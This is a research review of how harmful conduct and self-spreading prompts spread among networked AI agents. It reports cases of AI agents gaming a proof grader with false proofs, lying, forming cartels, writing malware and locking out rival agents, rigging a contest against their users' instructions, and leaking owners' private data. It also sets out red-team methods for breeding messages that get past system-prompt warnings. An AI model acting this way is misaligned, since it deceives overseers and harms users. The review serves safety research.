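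The same models also gave in readily in negotiations. Wu, Pappu and colleagues had a teammate push for its own division of some supplies and threaten to walk away. The leading models almost always asked what the teammate needed, but in 81 per cent of runs they then accepted its offer, which was worse for the team. The team lost little, since these deals still reached 95 per cent of the best possible total on average.

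A model's refusal of dangerous requests is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a peer's request to repeat a note, adopt a convention or drop a tedious check. This fits the mind virus experiments, where benign beliefs spread in more models than harmful ones. Models might also fail to resist a message whose harm becomes clear only after several steps.

### A swarm that both cheated and objected

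The studies so far tested one model at a time in situations that researchers had written. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2026, describes a fault that started inside a group of agents, without anyone planting it, and then spread.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents had a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library that automatically stored every proof the grading software accepted. They were told not to cheat and warned that any attempt would earn no credit, but only the grading software enforced this.

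In just under an hour, the agents genuinely solved 37 of the problems. Then one of them found a weakness in the grader that let false proofs pass. The library stored these proofs like any others, and agents searching it for good technique worked out the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, agents had used false proofs to claim all 34 remaining problems.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Nine per cent exploited the flaw without much hesitation, and another 5 per cent refused at first but later joined in. Twenty-four per cent objected. The other 62 per cent never noticed and kept working on real proofs until there were no problems left. Among the agents that knew about the cheat, objectors outnumbered cheaters by 24 to 14.

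tbreak reports that the agents all ran the same model with the same core instructions, apart from a mathematical persona that varied between agents. A difference in training therefore cannot explain why some cheated and others objected, a split that also appeared in repeated runs. The personas might have contributed, as might chance and what each agent read first.

The adoption rate also bears on the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined in and hardly any objected. Those agents had mostly found the board while looking for a way to cheat, whereas DeepMind gave its channels to all 100 agents from the start. A much smaller share of DeepMind's agents cheated, as one would expect if self-selection explained a good part of the Hugging Face figure. However, the models and tasks were different,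 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The same channels carried the fault and its correction

The objectors found the false proofs in the same library that spread them. One audited the entries, worked out what had happened and messaged three peers. Another confirmed the flaw in its own test file, declined to use it, posted a warning on the public board and quit. Others called for a boycott or asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems.

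None of this saved the remaining problems. The complaints went to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run, and tbreak reports that agents could not delete entries from the library or penalise each other. The warnings reached other agents, but those agents could only respond by refusing to cheat.

The researchers argue that this is a reason to let agents communicate openly. According to The Indian Express, they warn that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, and they recommend channels that people can monitor, with graduated sanctions and rules that the agents help to make. The Next Web adds that cutting off communication would have prevented the audit but not the cheating.

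That last point is only partly convincing. Without the library, each agent would have had to find the flaw for itself, and in the first hour only one did. A closed system would probably have had fewer cheaters as well as fewer auditors. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether anyone can act on a warning before the damage is done, and here nobody could. A warning that describes a cheat in detail may also teach it to agents that had not discovered it.

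### Peers' conduct as proof that something is allowed

A third explanation is that agents treat what their peers do as a guide to what is allowed. The best evidence for this is the 5 per cent who changed their minds. One of them had taken the threat of no credit seriously, but after watching peers submit false proofs without consequence, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". An agent in the Hugging Face attack likewise cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

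The DeepMind agent correctly concluded that nobody enforced the rule, but it did not come to believe that the rule had changed. If agents usually reason this way, visible and prompt penalties should work better than a sterner instruction.

Competition may also explain why agents copied the cheating. Each problem was permanently locked to the first agent that submitted an accepted answer, so honest agents lost their chance at any problem a cheating agent claimed first. One agent tried to keep up using genuine mathematics and started cheating only after others had taken problems it was working on. These agents might have cheated because of what they stood to lose, even if they never thought cheating was permitted. The experiment combined both pressures, so it can't separate their effects.

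Conversation experiments provide better evidence that seeing a group's opinion can be enough to make an agent conform. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents a private opinion and placed them in a group discussion. Some of the original prompts told them that others seemed supportive and gave them the goal of fitting in. Removing the statement about others' support lowered conformity by only 3 points on average across eight models, and removing the goal lowered it by 14. With both removed, GPT-4o still conformed 66 per cent of the time and Qwen3 235B 69 per cent.

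The agents in those discussions also underestimated disagreement, by 14 to 38 points in groups where 80 per cent privately disagreed. An agent that keeps its doubts to itself can therefore add to the apparent consensus that influences the next agent. Open objections, like those in DeepMind's swarm, give other agents some evidence against that consensus.

Conformity also seems to depend on who the peers are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that group identity affects how far a model conforms, and notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had begun to call themselves "the swarm". But agreeing with a group in conversation is a much smaller step than taking a prohibited action, and GPT-4o is an old model. These studies make the explanation plausible but don't show how much it contributes in serious cases.

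### Training to work under other agents

A fourth explanation is that training teaches agents to defer. Developers train models to work as sub-agents, and a model that is rewarded for carrying out an orchestrator's tasks could learn to treat any message from another agent as an assignment. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to others.

This is at least consistent with Anthropic's observation that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and response, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear rank. An agent with little practice at being an equal might fall back on the role of a subordinate. That is speculation, though, and the accommodating behaviour in the negotiations could equally come from general training to be helpful.

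The direct evidence is thin because it is mainly OpenAI's view of its own training. A proper test would train otherwise identical models with and without sub-agent tasks, then expose both to the same peer messages. According to The Decoder, METR has called for experiments of this kind, in which investigators remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes.

Anderson argues that deference is less troubling if it comes mostly from sub-agent training than if agents have learnt it as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks. A developer can change one kind of training exercise, but would find it harder to remove a strategy that works across many tasks.

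Making agents less deferential would also have a drawback. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which measures that helped models resist mistaken peers generally made them less receptive to correct ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and receptiveness on questions whose answers the model could derive, but the trade-off persisted on two other sets of questions. In DeepMind's swarm, an agent that ignored its peers altogether would have missed the objectors' warnings as well as the false proofs' apparent lesson.

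The four explanations can all be true, and how much each one matters probably differs between models. Agents' tendency to continue work already under way has the best experimental support, since RogueHandoff-20 and "History Anchors" both changed the history and measured the effect. The explanation based on sub-agent training has the weakest experimental support.

### From high susceptibility to high risk

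A model that follows an unsafe history half the time may still produce few cases in practice if it rarely receives one. In the third version of RogueHandoff-20, every agent received one. Suppose two companies each run a million sessions. In the first, the model follows an unsafe history 55 per cent of the time but receives one in only 1 of 100,000 sessions, which produces between five and six adoptions. In the second, the model follows such a history only 4 per cent of the time but receives one in 1 of 1,000 sessions, which produces 40 adoptions, about seven times as many as at the first company.

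No study described here measured how often agents see their peers' misconduct in ordinary use. In some systems, models may often see each other's work, because software that switches between cheap and expensive models mid-task routinely hands one model's session to another. That session may not contain misconduct, though. Agents can also overlook misconduct in a shared channel. Of DeepMind's 100 agents, 62 never noticed the false proofs in their library.

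Quick recovery would also limit spread, even among very susceptible agents, but these studies provide almost no information about it. "History Anchors" ended after one choice, and DeepMind's swarm ran out of problems within half an hour. RogueHandoff-20 recorded whether an agent did harm, but an agent that did none may have recovered, failed or run out of time. Quick recovery also would not have been enough in DeepMind's swarm, because the false proofs would have stayed in the library for other agents to read.

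High susceptibility therefore implies a high risk of widespread adoption only where agents often encounter unsafe conduct and are slow to abandon it. But a single adoption can cause harm even if the conduct spreads no further, since an agent that inherits a plan to delete legal records needs to follow it only once.

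## What keeps spread limited at present, and how firm is each limit?

The two firmest limits on spread are that some models refuse to pass on self-copying messages and that a short warning makes other models refuse too. Both worked almost perfectly in the mind virus experiments, but both depend on the agent recognising the message as self-copying. The other limits come from agents' tasks, how networks connect them, and attackers having easier methods. Several of these could weaken without anyone deciding to remove them.

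### The model behind the agent

Changing the model sometimes stopped the messages completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues took the action messages they had bred mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5 and tried them in chains of other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped them before the first hop. The first agent deleted the message the researchers had put in its persona file and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its persona file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku.

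Both resistant models objected to the self-copying, whatever the message carried. One Gemini agent refused, saying that a self-replicating mechanism is unsafe even if the payload is harmless. Sonnet's aversion was so strong that the researchers could not breed even a harmless action message that spread among Sonnet agents. They suggest that Sonnet behaves as if its system prompt always contained a warning about mind viruses.

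The paper finds that frontier models tend to be less susceptible, but GPT-5.4's results show that capability alone doesn't protect a model. Resistance also depends on the content. GPT-5.4 agents rejected AI supremacy in the coding team but accepted messages in the chain that asked for a harmful action. Sonnet 4.6 agents were immune in the chain but adopted the belief in AI welfare in the coding team, where it came up in a conversation about moral status. The chain messages instead asked agents to copy a block of text into their files. Sonnet 4.6 is therefore probably immune to messages that look like worms, but not to ideas from other agents in general.

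An operator can lose this protection by moving some agents to a cheaper, more susceptible model. A new version of the same model might also behave differently, so a test result holds only for the version tested.

### A short warning in the system prompt

The warning was a paragraph at the end of the standard persona file. It told the agent that some other agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that the sign of one was a request to do something and pass it on. The researchers used the first version a model produced, without trying to improve it. None of the four action messages spread among agents that had the warning.

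They then tried to breed messages that could get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 messages, none had spread beyond one hop. Usually the first new agent refused, though occasionally it carried out the action but did not pass the message on. The only message in this search that could infect a new agent did so about 5 per cent of the time, and its language about spreading was much subtler.

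The warning seems to work because it describes messages that tell agents to spread them, and in these experiments messages without a clear instruction to spread soon died out. To get around it, an attacker would need a message that agents keep passing on even though it never plainly asks them to.

The result is less certain because the researchers ran this search only on Haiku and normally tried each message only three times. A message that works 5 per cent of the time would fail all three trials about 86 per cent of the time, so the search may have missed some messages like this. The researchers accept that a jailbreak might persuade an agent to ignore its system prompt, though they expect that small changes to the warning would defeat most attempts.

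Besides refusing, warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its persona file. One agent cured this way recorded the tricks in the message and told itself not to follow its own files blindly. The formula for the share of immune agents needed to stop spread leaves out such cures, so a smaller share might be enough. But the paper doesn't give a cure rate, and the cure worked only because the infected agent was still willing to rewrite its instructions when a stranger gave it a good argument.

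The simplest way to lose this protection is for owners to leave the warning out, and on an open network nobody can make them add it.

### A job to do

Agents were most susceptible when they had no task and no defined persona. Giving them a coding task and a queue of further work lowered the infection rate, mainly because infected agents started up, found the files of an unfinished project and worked on it instead of passing the message on. One agent chose to keep a file advertising a cryptocurrency, but then asked its partner about the next step in a book-tracking app and never mentioned the advertisement.

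This agent was still infected, because the message stayed in its files. It might have passed the message on in a later session, once its queue was empty. Having a task can therefore delay spread without removing the infection, and it gives the least protection to agents that spend much of their time waiting for work.

The researchers gave some agents one of five strong personalities, including a pirate and a zen master, but these did not protect them from the action messages the way having a task did. The pirate, for example, used nautical language but agreed to everything.

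Tasks also protect only against content unrelated to them. In the Hugging Face attack, agents adopted other agents' methods because they were stuck on their tasks and the methods seemed to offer a solution. The same attention to a task that makes an agent less likely to pick up a message about whales would make it more likely to adopt a harmful shortcut that helps it finish its work.

### A system prompt that agents cannot edit

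Agents that carried the message in their editable persona file infected new agents about three times as often as agents that carried it in an ordinary file. An operator who makes the persona file read-only therefore removes the most effective place for a message to survive a reset. The software enforces this rule, so persuading the agent cannot undo it.

Ordinary files could still sustain spread in a network where each infected agent meets more than about six others. Making a file read-only also does nothing while the agent's context lasts. The coding team's agents, for example, stopped work on their project within a single session, and the software never loaded their memory files into their system prompts.

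Owners may find this protection inconvenient, because an agent that can update its own instructions can learn their preferences without them having to repeat themselves. OpenClaw's popularity suggests that many people accept the risk of allowing such updates. The protection also fails if the agent can run programs that have permission to change the file.

### Distrust and dilution on a social network

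Agents trusted strangers less when told they were on social media. The researchers changed only the prompt that woke the agent, telling it that its owner had signed it up to a network of agents, and infection fell substantially. Agents wrote that they could not verify who had sent the message, and some described requests to pass things on as social engineering.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a whole network of this kind by building a private copy of Moltbook called Clawstagram. They let six agents running on older Claude and Gemini models fill it with posts and comments. A clean agent then logged in and found the self-spreading message in the newest post. If it saved the message to its files, the researchers erased its context, moved the site's clock forward by two hours and let it log in again. The chain continued only if the agent then wrote a new post that could infect the next agent.

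Extensive searches with both breeding methods on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash found posts that infected the first agent on each model, but none that infected a second, even when the agents had empty persona files or the message was harmless.

Spread was limited mainly because infected agents wrote weaker versions of the message that had infected them. One message invited newcomers to follow a welcome ritual with a few definite steps. The agent it infected wrote a long reflection on arrival and identity that mentioned the steps only in passing. Other agents' posts, many of them about consciousness, had influenced what it wrote. Readers already distrusted posts and had plenty of others to read, so a weaker version had little chance of spreading further.

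Some features of Clawstagram made spread harder than it would be on a real site. When an infected agent returned, it often recognised the same few names, which may have made it less likely to post to them again. The posts also covered a narrow range of subjects. But the infected post was always the newest one, which made spread easier, while on a busy site most agents would never see it. The researchers believe that spread was easier overall on their copy than it would be on a real site, but they didn't test this directly.

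Ordinary malware avoided the dilution by using an installation script to rewrite the agent's persona and memory files, so the agent no longer had to copy the message faithfully. This hybrid attack infected the next agent about 60 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash but only about 5 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, and it did not work on Haiku.

Even a 5 per cent success rate is not negligible for a public post. If later hops succeeded as often as the first, the post would keep spreading once each infected agent's posts had more than 20 readers. At 60 per cent, two readers would be enough. The researchers tested only one hop, so later hops could succeed less often.

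Records from Moltbook itself are consistent with the failure on Clawstagram. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to 18 March 2026 and found about 2,000, written by about 400 accounts, that tried to start something like a mind virus. The clearest attempt was an invitation to post in a particular forum and add the invitation to all future posts. Seven accounts with closely matched timing wrote most of the posts, and the researchers think one person probably ran them. A few other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did, and the message spread at most one step beyond those accounts.

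A campaign for an invented religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people online, so the agents' human owners may have caused some of the spread. Its installation command replaced an agent's persona file, much as the hybrid on Clawstagram did, but fewer than ten posts by other agents repeated the command.

### Several hops, and a message that managed them

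A message can fail at every hop. If it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each one, a message that has to pass along a single line of agents will survive four hops about 6 per cent of the time. This matters most to an attacker who wants to reach one particular agent deep inside a company. In the coding team, most messages stopped at the go-between.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a message that did not have this problem. The researchers tested a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. They were activated every few minutes and could post in a forum, message each other and trade. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of shared history.

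The researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a game, that asked for its owner's private wallet data and told it to pass the request on. All six agents in the test group handed over the data and chose another agent to forward the message to. The message then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls that the victims' owners paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached the platform's action limit.

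An action limit is firm in the sense that software enforces it whatever the agent believes. But here it ended the outbreak only after all six agents had disclosed private data. It limited the length of the outbreak and the computing bill, but protecting the data would have required a lower limit.

This one success with six agents shows that messages can cross several hops on a working platform between agents with their own owners and histories. Microsoft Research gives no infection rate, and a single success is too little to tell how often such a message would succeed. The agents kept their context between activations, so the message did not have to be saved in a file. The game may also have made the request look harmless, but the researchers did not compare it with a plain request.

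The choice of model could be another reason. Microsoft notes that in an earlier simulated marketplace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, while even GPT-5 struggled in the network tests. Microsoft sees this as evidence that networks create new weaknesses, but the comparison changes both the model and the setting, so either could explain the difference.

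Two other attacks on the platform are relevant to limits described above. In one, the attacker asked an agent to act as another agent's "onboarding buddy" and report back. The agent turned the short instruction into a friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the target revealed its owner's medical schedule and other private details. Rewording had diluted the posts on Clawstagram, but here it made the request more convincing and hid the attacker. In the other attack, three fake accounts backed up each other's story about an audit. Many agents complied, and one added the attacker's text to its own system prompt.

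A few agents took up protective habits without anyone telling them to. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its owner's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Like the objectors in DeepMind's swarm, these agents used the same channels as the harmful content, but here the warning seems to have changed other agents' behaviour.

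Microsoft Research doesn't report how many refusals the manifesto caused or how much it reduced the success of attacks. Agents might have refused a familiar attack anyway and used the manifesto's words to explain why. The habits are also hard to rely on because they depended on a few agents happening to develop them and on others voting for their posts.

### Easier ways to attack

Attackers have had little reason to use self-spreading messages, partly because such messages take a lot of work to make. Based on the settings Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, one search in the chain took up to about 750 short conversations between agents, and they then tested the best messages in longer chains. This is probably too much work for a prankster but well within reach of an organised group.

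A message that works on one model may also fail on another. The hybrid, for example, did poorly on models other than Gemini 3 Flash. But the action messages bred on Haiku usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as Haiku. An attacker who breeds messages on a fairly resistant model may therefore find that they also work on several others without extra work.

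The stronger reason is that simpler attacks, such as breaking into one agent or flooding a site with posts, often achieve the same thing. Activity on Moltbook suggests that attackers understand this. About half of the 1.4 million posts in the researchers' data mentioned a single token that was the subject of a spam campaign, and the best-known self-spreading messages also relied on a few accounts posting repeatedly.

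This limit might disappear without warning because it depends on attackers' calculations, not on any property of the agents. Those calculations would change if attackers could reach valuable agents only through other agents.

### Conduct that carries no instruction to spread

The warning and the resistant models have worked against messages that openly asked agents to copy them. Much of the spread in earlier incidents involved no such request. The false proofs in DeepMind's library spread because agents searching for good technique found them there. Anderson describes an agent that cited its peers' conduct during the Hugging Face attack, and it had not been asked to recruit others either. In these cases, an agent looking for the sign described in the warning would have found nothing to refuse.

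On Microsoft Research's platform, an attacker persuaded one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to support it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, but one agent wrote 108 of them, so the total exaggerates how widely the claim had spread. Some agents invented evidence of their own, and one that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. Nobody had told the agents to pass the claim on. They joined because the thread was prominent and others seemed to believe it.

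Hidden associations like those in *Thought Virus* are harder still to refuse, because the agent doesn't notice their influence. Papadopoulos and colleagues also say they cannot rule out a message that never mentions spreading but still leads Sonnet 4.6 to spread the content.

A broader warning might cover some of this by telling agents that a peer's conduct is not permission, or that the number of agents making a claim is not evidence for it. One agent on Microsoft's platform made the second point when it rejected the fake auditors, saying "a chorus is not a credential". But general rules have worked less well than the specific warning. DeepMind told all 100 of its agents not to cheat, and 14 cheated anyway. A rule against a recognisable kind of message is easier to follow than one that requires an agent to judge whether ordinary-looking work is sound.

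### The cost to cooperation

Defences that reduce spread can also make agents worse at working together. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) found this tendency in a simulated chemical facility, where malicious instructions spread from one compromised agent to the rest. The defences tested were general safety instructions and "vaccines" that gave agents false memories of having dealt safely with a malicious message.

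This is an early result from simple agents running on models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and current models may be better at telling a harmful request from an unusual one. Still, the mind virus warning resembles the safety instructions in that test, so it may have a similar side effect. Many legitimate requests also fit the warning's description, such as when a team needs every agent to adopt a new build procedure and tell the next agent about it. One warned agent in the mind virus experiments apologised in case the message it had refused was a genuine systems test. The experiments measured how well the warning stopped infection, but a fair assessment of its drawbacks would also need to include how often it stops legitimate requests.

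More recent work suggests the trade-off persists. Hussain and Nielbo found a version of it: resistance to mistaken peers usually reduced receptiveness to correct ones. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) extends the trade-off to monitoring and controls on coordination. It describes securing large networks without assuming trustworthy agents or tightly controlled channels as an open problem. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes trade-offs between security, performance and coordination in its definition of the field.

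Measuring how much defences hinder useful work requires tests that score both security and task completion. *WeClawArena* (2026) is a benchmark that does this for agents that belong to different users. In its trading scenario, agents must share proposals and votes to reach a decision but keep their private strategies secret. An agent that refused every request would keep its secrets but fail to trade. Attacks can come through misleading messages or poisoned market data.

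The trade-off affects how long a defence will last. If a warning makes agents reject routine handovers, their operators will be tempted to soften or remove it, which would make the network more susceptible even if the models and attackers stayed the same. Microsoft Research recommends limits on hops and message rates, quarantine for suspected outbreaks and records of where messages came from. These measures don't require agents to recognise an attack, but limits on hops and rates would slow useful warnings as well as harmful messages.

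### The limits in order of firmness

A limit is firmer if researchers have tried hard to break it and it is unlikely to disappear unnoticed. Ranking limits this way partly depends on judgement, and the top two rankings hold only for messages that openly ask agents to spread them.

| Limit, firmest first | Main evidence | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | No message in over 150 spread past one hop, on Haiku only | Owners who omit it; content with no request to pass it on |
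| Resistant host model | Sonnet 4.6 rejected even harmless self-copying messages in the chain | A change of model; ideas that arrive as ordinary conversation |
| System prompt that agents cannot edit | Carriers without the message in their system prompt infected 17 per cent of new agents, against 55 per cent | Editable persona files; scripts that rewrite them; long-lasting contexts |
| Cap on actions | Ended the outbreak on Microsoft's platform, after all six agents had leaked data | A high cap; harm that takes only one action |
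| Distrust and dilution on open networks | No bred post infected a second agent on Clawstagram | Malware that does the copying; senders that agents trust |
| Having a task | Infected agents forgot to pass the message on | Idle time; content that helps with the task |
| Attackers' easier options | Spam made up about half of the Moltbook data | Valuable agents reachable only through others; cheaper searches |
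| Need for several hops | Most messages stopped at the go-between in the coding team, but one crossed six hops on Microsoft's platform | Messages that agents copy exactly; a request that looks harmless |

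## How do larger numbers and greater capability change the risk?

Adding agents makes outbreaks more frequent, but it makes each outbreak larger only if the agents also have more contacts or are easier to persuade. The effect of capability is harder to judge, because a more capable agent is better at noticing that a peer is lying but can also work for longer, reach more peers and use force sooner. The argument that spread could one day be catastrophic depends on both the number of agents and their capability continuing to grow.

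### More agents and more contacts

In September 2026, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running at a time on one internal platform. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent completes ten sessions a day and that one session in 100,000 starts a harmful deviation. The platform would then have three harmful deviations a day, while a firm with 30 agents would have one about every eleven months.

If R is the same in both places, the platform's outbreaks are no larger than the firm's, and each agent is no more likely to be infected. But events that are very rare at the firm become fairly common on the platform. If one seed in 1,000 lands on an agent that can do serious damage, this would happen about once a year on the platform and once in 900 years at the firm.

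Extra contacts raise R. If every agent in a team messages every other and p is 0.1, a team of six gives each agent five contacts and an R of 0.5. Doubling the team to twelve gives each agent eleven contacts and raises R to 1.1, which is past the threshold of 1.

Real teams may not use all the links they have. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a shared forum and code repository. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes, then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, shared files fairly often and still got most of their changes accepted. If later models work like Sonnet 5, better teamwork will bring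 agents into more contact through files.

Companies also have a reason to connect their agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The group running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. But it used about four times as much text, and about half the flaws it found were in places the separate agents hadn't been told to search. Where both searched, they were about equally efficient, but they found only 12 of the same flaws. Connecting agents therefore seems to help them find additional flaws, even if it doesn't make each agent much more productive.

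Agents can also come into contact through the tools they make. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, warns that coding agents may build tools for other agents faster than people can oversee them. A harmful instruction in such a tool could reach everyone who installs it, much as an infected add-on did in the tests on OpenClaw.

### When thousands of agents share a model

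Adding agents gives less protection if the new ones are copies of the old ones. Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar instructions made very similar choices. In one early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the queue accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

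Most of these failures don't require any agent to follow another, although Anthropic describes them as failures from conformity. Eighteen agents that start at the same moment and pick the same name probably do so out of a shared habit. A forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent the flooded queue, as Anthropic suggests, but a harmful idea could also reach all of them through it.

Correlated failure changes the worst case more than the average. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and the chance that 50 fail on the same day is negligible. If failures are perfectly correlated, no agents fail on about 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day. The average is ten failures a day in both cases. With 100,000 perfectly correlated agents, a day when they all fail is just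 as likely, but a hundred times as many agents fail.

Anderson thinks developers underestimate this kind of event. He describes two ways many agents could turn harmful at about the same time. A harmful idea could pass between them, or each could react directly to something in an environment they share, such as a code repository or a popular website. The two could also combine. If a file in a shared repository changed the conduct of 500 agents, the spread between agents would start from all 500. An R of only 0.5 would then add another 500 infected agents, even though a test of R would have suggested that outbreaks stay small.

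Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. This variation should make failures less correlated across the internet, but a company that runs thousands of copies of one model on similar work benefits less from it.

### Tipping points

Some ideas spread only after enough agents hold them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied populations of agents that tended to move towards the majority opinion. The researchers added "stubborn" agents that kept arguing for a misaligned position. Once the stubborn agents exceeded a critical share of the population, the other agents adopted the position and kept it after the stubborn agents left.

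The reproduction number (R) could be near zero because a single carrier persuades nobody, even if a hundred carriers arriving together could convert the whole population. A test that introduces one infected agent at a time would therefore reveal little about the danger.

An attacker with a fixed number of accounts will find a larger population harder to tip. If the share of stubborn agents needed to tip a population were 10 per cent, the attacker would need ten in a population of 100 but 1,000 in a population of 10,000. If many agents failed in the same way, however, they could form a group of that size without an attacker.

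The study also reports that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, so greater capability may make more opinions prone to tipping. But as in other conformity experiments, the agents changed only their opinions.

### Permissions several hops away

As companies divide work among specialised agents, an outside message may have to pass through several agents to reach the ones that can approve payments or change production systems. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect this to make self-spreading messages more useful to attackers, who might also need to influence a large share of an organisation's agents to redirect the whole organisation.

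Being several hops away protects the valuable agent, but repeated attempts weaken that protection. If a message has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each hop, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of surviving three. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 74 per cent. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because the outcomes of the attempts are correlated and each failure gives the company a chance to notice.

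Dividing permissions is still worthwhile. It gives attackers a reason to try self-spreading messages, but they must then succeed three times instead of once.

### Why a large outbreak is hard to clear

How quickly a company can reset infected agents can determine whether an outbreak ends. Suppose a company can reset 100 agents a day, and each infected agent infects one more every five days. An outbreak of 400 agents produces 80 new infections a day, so it shrinks. An outbreak of 1,000 produces 200 a day, so it grows. The threshold is 500 infected agents, where new infections equal resets. If the company doubles its number of agents without increasing how many it can reset each day, an outbreak is more likely to pass that threshold before the company reacts.

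Because of such reinfection, Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that operators may have to reset most infected agents at once, unless they can also make the agents immune. Adding the warning about mind viruses during each reset steadily reduces the number of agents that can still be infected.

Incomplete clean-up can also select for content that is harder to remove, because a filter that deletes only the versions of a message it detects leaves the others in place. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares agents with bacteria and warns that weak defences give rogue agents a dangerous training signal. It therefore recommends keeping some more capable models out of general use, so that the models used to monitor and intervene have not been exposed to the agents they may need to control.

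### Better detection of unreliable peers

Anthropic tested whether an agent could work out that an informant was lying. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports.

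Newer models did better. As the dishonest scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on the route task fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

A second experiment tested almost the opposite skill. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while those favouring the right one were spread among individual members. To succeed, a member had to recognise that its own evidence mattered, and the others had to give that evidence more weight than the apparent consensus.

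Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time over 400 trials, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so groups running most models did worse after discussion than if they had guessed. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, which means the models could judge the evidence once they had it.

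These results bear on whether a group can stop harmful spread, because an agent that notices a fault in a shared practice is like the group member with unique evidence. With most of these models, its peers would probably have outvoted it. Mythos 5 did best at both doubting a liar and listening to a dissenter, which suggests that a more capable model can improve at both, even though earlier work found a trade-off between the two.

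The protection covers only some kinds of spread. The dishonest scout revealed its dishonesty by contradicting others. But the posts that drew agents into the attack on Hugging Face were useful mostly because they were true, so even an agent that could detect every lie could have accepted them.

### Conflicts that newer models settle, sometimes by force first

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents receive incompatible orders. Three copies of a model had four hours to convert the same software, each to a different programming language. They did not know about each other at first. The researchers ran this test 120 times for each model.

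With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents shut down each other's programs and accounts, and some wrote self-replicating malware. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcibly locking out its rivals or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. The agents often worked out that the others had conflicting orders, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human.

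Agents can do a good deal of damage before they reach a truce, and the final outcome may not show it. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked other agents out before resolving the conflict, and that in some runs Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 later reversed the lockout and made peace. Those runs appear to be among the 98 per cent. An agent in a test can undo a lockout by restoring its rival's access, but on a live system the lockout might already have interrupted a payment run or removed the account an operator needs to step in.

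Some of the truces also went against the users' interests. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust considered how to choose measures that looked neutral but would favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. They did so because of a peer's persuasive proposal, although no agent had sent a malicious message.

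Training agents to resist one another can have side effects. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a competitive business simulation. Anthropic attributed this to business training combined with training to withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training, so it is unclear how much of it came from the training to withstand hostile agents.

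### The missing measurement of persuasion

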